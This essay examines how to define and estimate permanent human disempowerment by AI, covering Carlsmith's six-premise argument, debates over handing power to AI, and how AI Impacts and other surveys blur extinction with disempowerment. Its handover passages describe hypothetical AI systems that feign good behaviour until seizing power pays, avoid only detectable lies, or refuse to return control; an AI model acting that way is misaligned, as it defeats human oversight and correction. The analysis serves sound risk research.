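$$Q = P(\text{no permanent loss of influence} \mid \text{hazardous process})$$

Suppose ministers in two countries sign whatever their AI systems put in front of them. The first country still trains civil servants and has to renew its AI contract every two years. The second has dismissed its civil servants and can't read its own tax records without the AI. People in both countries have equally little influence today, but those in the first have a much better chance of recovering it. People can also have as much influence as they ever had and almost no chance of keeping it, as on the evening before an irrevocable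 handover to AI.

Neither quantity has an agreed measure. Sienicki and Sienicki say that their range from 0 to 1 isn't a calibrated scale, and they don't estimate the probability for any real case. They also say that nobody can yet put AI's capabilities and people's capacity to control them on a common scale and subtract one from the other. Their framework therefore can't show how close humanity is to disempowerment.

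It does help to avoid some mistakes in adding up risks. Let C be a disaster on the scale of civilisation, E any of the three endpoints, and Q<sub>C</sub> the chance of avoiding all three endpoints after such a disaster. Then

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q_C) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and that humanity would avoid all three endpoints after 80% of such disasters. Disasters then contribute 10% × 20% = 2% to the chance of existential catastrophe. If there is also a 3% chance of losing influence for good without any disaster, the total is 5%, and someone who studied only disasters would miss more than half of it.

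The chance of recovery can also be misleading by itself. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10%, and humanity would recover in 80% of cases, so the risk of a permanent loss through disaster is 2%. New safety rules might cut the chance of a disaster to 3%, but prevent mostly the milder ones, so that humanity would recover in only two-thirds of the remaining cases. Recovery after a disaster would then be less likely, but the risk of a permanent loss would have halved to 1%.

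### How would anyone know?

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove a loss is permanent. To show that it is permanent, you would have to explain why there is no realistic way to recover. Bostrom asks for the same kind of explanation for collapse, because one would expect people to rebuild even after a nuclear war.

The explanation might be easier to give for AI than for a war. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. AI systems that sought to keep power would work against anyone who tried to take it back. He is also doubtful about compromises in which humans share power with misaligned systems they can't remove, because systems with long-term goals would have a continuing reason to increase their share.

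"Permanent" also means close to forever. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" when he discusses how soon a mature civilisation needs to start producing value. If AI systems ruled Earth for ten thousand years before humans regained control and flourished for the next billion, humanity's long-term potential would hardly change. But some four hundred generations would have had no say in anything important, and this would still be an AI apocalypse by the BedeutungOnline definition, which sets no minimum length.

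People living through a takeover couldn't be sure it was permanent. Greaves shows that this is awkward for any definition that depends on how much value the future actually loses. Shortly after an AI-assisted dictatorship took over the world, observers might want to call it an existential catastrophe, but they would be wrong if it fell ten years later. Such a definition could also include innocent acts. Helping somebody across the road would arguably be an existential catastrophe if it unpredictably led to a permanent dictatorship a century later.

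One solution is to use the future's expected value, the average of its possible values weighted by their likelihood. A dictatorship that will probably last forever lowers the expected value a lot on its first day, even if it turns out not to last. But Carlsmith notes that if the probabilities are just somebody's beliefs, bad news can lower the expected value too. Learning that the universe was much smaller than you thought could then count as an existential catastrophe, even though nothing had happened.

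Ord deliberately leaves open how to calculate humanity's potential, but one simple approach he mentions is to take the best future still open to us. An AI that ruled Earth could always decide to return control to humans, so in one sense the best future would remain open, however unlikely it was. By that test, losing all influence to an AI that will never return it might not reduce humanity's potential at all. A usable definition therefore has to account in some way for how probable the good futures are.

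### Carlsmith's last premise

Carlsmith treats whether humans lose power and whether that loss is a catastrophe as separate questions. His argument about what happens by 2070 has six steps, and he gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power would help them. | 65% | 65% |
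| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% | 5.4% |
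| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

or about 5%. Permanence is already part of the fifth premise, which leaves the sixth to deal with value. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes the same separation in its version of the argument.

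If you thought it was a coin toss whether the AI systems would make something good of the future, you might put the last premise at 50%:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.50 \approx 0.027$$

The risk of existential catastrophe would fall to about 2.7%, but the risk of permanent disempowerment would still be 5.4%.

These figures are much less precise than they look. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%. The figures also cover only AI systems that seek power because of problems with their goals, so they exclude cases like a dictator with perfectly obedient machines.

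Carlsmith says he hadn't thought very much about the 95%. He considers a few reasons it might be too high. One is that all sufficiently intelligent beings may come to want similar things, because those things are right and intelligent beings can see that. He doubts this. If you program an AI to lose at chess and then make it more intelligent, it will get better at losing rather than realise that it ought to win.

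Carlsmith finds it harder to rule out that intelligent systems would converge on some form of cooperation, since cooperating can benefit them. But a system far more powerful than humans might gain little by treating them well. The AI systems might also be conscious and happy, or partly share our values. Any of these could make the future better than Carlsmith expects, though it would be reckless to count on that.

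### Handing over power on purpose

The sixth premise concerns unintended disempowerment. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may eventually be right, but he wants people to choose it knowingly. He doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to rule over the AI systems they build. Some of those systems might have legitimate claims to political rights.

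A supporter of a full handover can go further by citing Forethought's argument that AI systems will make much better decisions than people. Systems that shared our values might also prevent catastrophes that we would blunder into. Bostrom thinks that superintelligent advice would make a civilisation less likely to ruin itself, but advice only helps if people follow it, and a government can ignore even excellent advice.

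Keeping humans in charge isn't automatically safe by his definition, either. If people never allowed civilisation to become much better than it is now, they would be destroying its potential. A good handover might even be an "existential eucatastrophe", a term Greaves borrows from Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. The same handover would also be an AI apocalypse if people gave up their influence completely.

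*The choice may be impossible to take back.* Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked wonderful but turned out to be badly flawed. Because we may be confused about what is valuable, he thinks it is a great advantage to be able to keep learning and change direction.

The supporter could answer that a well-aligned AI would give power back if people asked. In that case, people would have delegated power without losing their influence, because they would still have the final say. The case is harder if the AI refuses because it thinks people are making a mistake. It might be right, but if it is wrong, nobody can correct it.

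A legal right to take power back could also become useless if people lost the skills to run things themselves.

*Governing yourself may be worth something even if you do it badly.* Most adults wouldn't want a guardian to choose their job, spouse and home, even if the guardian chose very well. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes building a more just society and searching for knowledge. Adams cares about the shape of human history as well as how good people's lives are at any given time. He isn't discussing AI, but his view suggests an objection to handing control to machines. If machines designed the just society and made all the discoveries, people would get the results of the project without carrying it out.

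This objection shows that a handover would involve a loss, though perhaps not one large enough to make it an existential catastrophe. If the machines ended war and most disease, many people would think losing self-government was worth it. Greaves allows that, in principle, a large enough loss of something other than welfare could be an existential catastrophe. But the loss of self-government would qualify only if self-government made up most of the value of the future, which is a strong claim about a future that might contain 10<sup>16</sup> lives.

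*People may be unable to check an AI's values.* The case for a handover assumes that the AI is well aligned, but the people deciding would have to rely on evidence that could be wrong. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, acknowledges that training is far from perfect and that a model could turn out to have harmful values. For the current period of development, it asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when Claude is confident that doing so would be right. This is meant to let people find and correct such problems before they spread.

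Good behaviour might not show that an AI system can be trusted. Carlsmith, who also wrote significant parts of Anthropic's document, warns in his 2021 report that penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would catch. A misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years, until seizing power was worth the risk. A more capable system could better predict what people would notice, so a clean record would be much weaker evidence of trustworthiness in a superintelligence than in a bus driver.

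People have always handed power to others without being able to read their minds. A voter can't see a candidate's real motives, but she can vote against him in four years if he turns out to be corrupt. Being unable to check an AI's goals is therefore most dangerous when people can't take back the power they give it. If they handed over power for a trial period and had a working way to take it back, they could recover from a mistake. But a clever enough AI might behave well until the trial was over, so the trial would have to last as long as people needed protection.

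Waiting until people can check an AI's goals would sacrifice little of humanity's potential on Bostrom's timescale, where even a million years is brief, as long as humans don't destroy that potential in the meantime. But the delay could do great harm to people alive today, because a better government might have cured their illnesses or prevented the war that killed them.

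## What outcome do surveys and risk estimates count?

Many published estimates of AI risk combine several outcomes into one percentage. The best-known come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In its main question on the subject, AI Impacts asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

### Two outcomes in one number

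An answer of 10% doesn't show whether the researcher was thinking of a virus that kills everyone, an AI government that nobody can ever remove, or some mixture of the two.

Respondents also have to decide what "similarly" means. The disempowerment has to be about as permanent and severe as extinction, but the question provides no way to compare them. One researcher might count a rich, peaceful world whose laws humans can't change, while another might think that no outcome people survive is as bad as extinction, and estimate only the chance of extinction.

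The wording also covers some disasters that wouldn't be an AI apocalypse in BedeutungOnline's sense, such as the terrorists' virus described earlier. It's less clear whether it covers rule by a thousand people with obedient machines, because the question is about disempowerment of the human *species*.

### The 2023 survey

The third survey took place in autumn 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. AI Impacts had three versions of the question and randomly gave each person one of them:

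| Version | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the ordinary average. The mean is much higher here because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. For example, five people who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, the same as the group that got the first version. A journalist could accurately report either number, but the mean is about three times as high and sounds more alarming.

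Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%" in one place, but that can't be right, because if 51.4% of a group had answered above 10%, the group's median would be above 10%, and none of the medians is.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* described the result as a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". But the 5% also included disempowerment, which Gizmodo's description omits. The description also mentions loss of control, which was only in the second version of the question, where the median was 10%.

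### Why did the narrower question get a higher answer?

If humans can't control AI and it kills everyone, then advances in AI have killed everyone. The second version therefore covers only some of the futures the first covers and can't be more probable, but its median estimate was twice as high. AI Impacts asked much smaller groups the same two questions in 2022, and the medians were also 5% and 10%.

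Each researcher saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The 2023 result is also unlikely to be due to chance, because the means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error (how much such a difference typically varies by chance).

But the medians exaggerate the gap. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so just a few more answers of 10% or above can move a group's median from 5% to 10%.

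Psychologists have found the same pattern with other disasters. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second group gave higher figures, even though the first group's flood could have had any cause, including an earthquake. A specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine, and "human inability to control" AI may have made extinction easier for the researchers to imagine. Some of them may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans couldn't control AI.

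An older question, which nearly everyone in the 2023 survey also answered, raises a similar puzzle. AI Impacts told them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% for the worst outcome in the first survey. In 2023 the median was again 5%, and the mean was 9%.

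Extinction is only an example here, so a temporary dictatorship or a worldwide famine might also count. The mean was little more than half of the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment, although one would expect a broader outcome to get a higher figure. The format may explain this, since giving more to the worst outcome meant giving less to the other four.

### The fourth survey

The fourth survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that answers to the first version of the question this time had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The 1,489 answers to all three versions had a mean of 18.2%. Of these researchers, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

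The median doubled in a year, but reporting that alone would be misleading. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the median probably jumped from one round number to the next again.

The answers were more than 18 months old when they came out, so they don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face. AI Impacts also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals it draws on.

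In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, while another quarter gave 25% or more, some as much as 100%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. But some of the disagreement may be about what counts as severe disempowerment, and the survey can't separate this from disagreement about what AI will do.

### Did the framing exaggerate the risk?

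In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a January 2024 Scientific American article about the 2023 survey, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that many of the questions came from the perspective of people who already fear an existential catastrophe. Dietterich, who had declined to take part, noted that some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher expects.

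That is true of the older question with five outcomes, but not of the three versions about extinction and disempowerment. The question he objected to also produced the lowest figures. Still, the researchers saw the extinction question near the end of the survey, after a series about superhuman machines, and that order may have made such machines seem more likely.

Another critic in the article complained that the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. But specifying a cause could make the exaggeration worse, because respondents gave higher estimates in the version that specified one.

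AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods mostly addresses a different concern, that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to respond. In 2023, 15% of those invited did, which is fairly normal for a survey of this size, according to research that AI Impacts cites. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Those who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of superhuman machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

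This is a good answer to the suspicion about who took part, but it doesn't show what the participants meant by their answers. AI Impacts did test its questions by having people think aloud as they answered. That can reveal that a phrase confuses people, but it's less likely to reveal that two people are each sure what "severe" means but understand it differently.

Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme effect of wording. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. People who had seen examples of the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower estimates. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training with numbers might partly protect them from this effect, but didn't test it.

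AI Impacts argues that the figures refute a common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. It doesn't claim that they are reliable forecasts, but even rough figures are enough to show that some people in the field are worried. The figures are much less useful to a government choosing between preventing engineered viruses and keeping humans in charge of its ministries, because it would need separate figures for extinction and disempowerment.

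A probability estimate also doesn't show what someone worries about most. Portfolio mentions another study, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with AI Impacts' results, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about fake videos.

### Asking about one outcome at a time

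*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), brought together 22 people who disagreed about the dangers of AI to look for the reasons, a method known as adversarial collaboration. It asked them separate questions about extinction, population decline, human wellbeing and AI takeover. A participant who thought AI systems would probably take over but leave people alive could then give a high figure for takeover and a low one for extinction.

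The participants still disagreed when asked clearer questions. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Both groups answered the same question, so its wording can't explain the gap.

FRI has also used death tolls. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, FRI asked in late spring 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. It would be fairly easy to check whether this had happened, but like the thresholds in California's law, the threshold would not count a bloodless takeover.

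Another 2026 question, from the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, comes closer to measuring loss of influence. Experts put the chance that two more of the largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040 at roughly 25% if AI progress is rapid. A great many people would then lose influence, although other humans might gain it. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, already rates how democratic each country is, so FRI can look up the answer in 2040.

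Other surveys are much vaguer. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports an October 2026 survey by the technology news site Cybernews, in which more than four in ten of 103 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to a "catastrophe" caused by AI this century. A catastrophe could be anything from a long power cut to the death of everyone, so this survey may have counted very different outcomes from the AI Impacts survey, even though it seems to confirm its results.

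### The same question at Harvard

In March 2026, an audience at Harvard University answered almost the same question as the AI researchers. The event was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its co-author Nate Soares gave a short talk, then discussed the arguments with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer was between 40% and 60% before the talk and between 60% and 80% afterwards.

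These figures are far higher than the researchers' 5% or 10%, but they come from people who chose to attend an evening event about a book with that title. About 180 people attended, and the results cover the 89 who completed the survey both before and after. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this group was largely self-selected, and that people who have just heard someone argue that AI will kill everyone may feel some pressure to agree.

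Kestin and Soares also changed the question. They told people to assume that AI companies would carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of extinction or disempowerment if nobody interferes, but only a 5% chance if governments do. If you also think there is an 80% chance that governments will interfere, your overall estimate is

$$0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 14\%$$

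You would answer 50% at Harvard and 14% in AI Impacts' survey without having changed your mind about anything.

The audience also had to choose from seven ranges, starting with "under 5%", while the AI researchers could write any number. Kestin and Soares treat everyone in a range as having chosen its midpoint, so they report that the median rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose by only about 6 percentage points, because 61% of people didn't change their answer. Newcomers to the subject were the most likely to raise their estimate. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but ten people are too few to show much.

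### p(doom)

People who follow AI often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to doom, but "doom" has no agreed definition. Some people use it to mean that everyone dies, while others also include futures in which humans survive but permanently lose their power.

In the September 2026 debate, several people gave figures of about 10%. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The article's opening summary gives the period as "this decade", which ends about six years earlier. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, thought a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within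 a decade was not unreasonable, but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

Those two figures can be compared because both give the chance of everyone dying within ten years. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, but it gives no date. The 10% median in AI Impacts' latest survey has no deadline and covers disempowerment as well as extinction. All four figures would look similar in a list of p(doom) estimates.

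News reports can also describe a different outcome from the one a researcher named. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Christiano may well think that such a loss of control would kill everyone, but the quoted words don't mean that.

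Two people who mean the same thing by doom may still make different assumptions about how the world will respond to AI. A reader commenting on Hanania's post suggests that some estimates of doom are low because the forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Using such an estimate to argue against restrictions would be a mistake, because the estimate assumes them.

Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% is easier to compare with others because he defined the outcome as an existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by AI systems that seek power.

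### How the same beliefs become 2%, 10% or 12%

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, and a 10% chance that it will permanently disempower humans who go on living. The two outcomes can't both happen, so she can add the figures to get 12%. Ben puts extinction at 10% and disempowerment at 2%.

| Question | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause human extinction? | 2% | 10% |
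| Will AI permanently disempower humans who survive? | 10% | 2% |
| Will AI do one or the other? | 12% | 12% |

If somebody asked Anna for her p(doom), she could honestly say 2%, 10% or 12%, depending on which outcomes she counted. If she and Ben both say 12%, they seem to agree, but Ben puts the chance of extinction at 10%, five times Anna's 2%. A newspaper that reported Anna's 12% as her estimate of extinction would overstate it by a factor of six.

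She could also give other answers to AI Impacts' wording. If she thinks futures in which the disempowerment is as severe as extinction account for only 4 of the 10 percentage points, she should answer 2% + 4% = 6%.

Her probability of an AI apocalypse in BedeutungOnline's sense is different from all of these figures because, of the extinctions, it includes only those in which AI takes humans' place. If those are half of the extinctions, her probability is 10% + 1% = 11%.

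### What would a usable question specify?

A question about losing influence over Earth would have to specify at least five things:

- *The outcome.* Extinction and disempowerment need separate questions. "Disempowerment" also needs a description that different people will picture in roughly the same way, such as AI systems having the final say over laws, public spending and armies.
- *The cause.* People need to know whether to count a dictator with obedient machines or only AI systems that nobody controls. They also need to know whether to assume that governments will try to prevent the outcome.
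- *The date.* A fixed year is better than "within a decade", which gets a day later every day.
- *Permanence.* Nobody can wait forever to see whether a loss is permanent. A question could require instead that the situation lasts a hundred years, at the price of including some losses that people would eventually reverse.
- *Who must be affected.* People need to know whether all humans must lose their influence or only most of them.

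For example, researchers could ask: "How likely is the following scenario? By the end of 2100, AI systems have the final say over laws, public spending and armies in countries with at least 90% of the world's people. For the next hundred years, no human or group of humans can overrule them, but at least a million people remain alive throughout."

This question is clumsy, and its thresholds are arbitrary. If AI systems ruled 85% of the world's people, the outcome wouldn't count, though it would hardly be much better than if they ruled 90%. Many respondents would also have to think about the question for longer than they'd like. But a researcher's estimate of a 10% chance would no longer include the chance of a virus killing everyone, and a separate question could cover rule by a thousand people.
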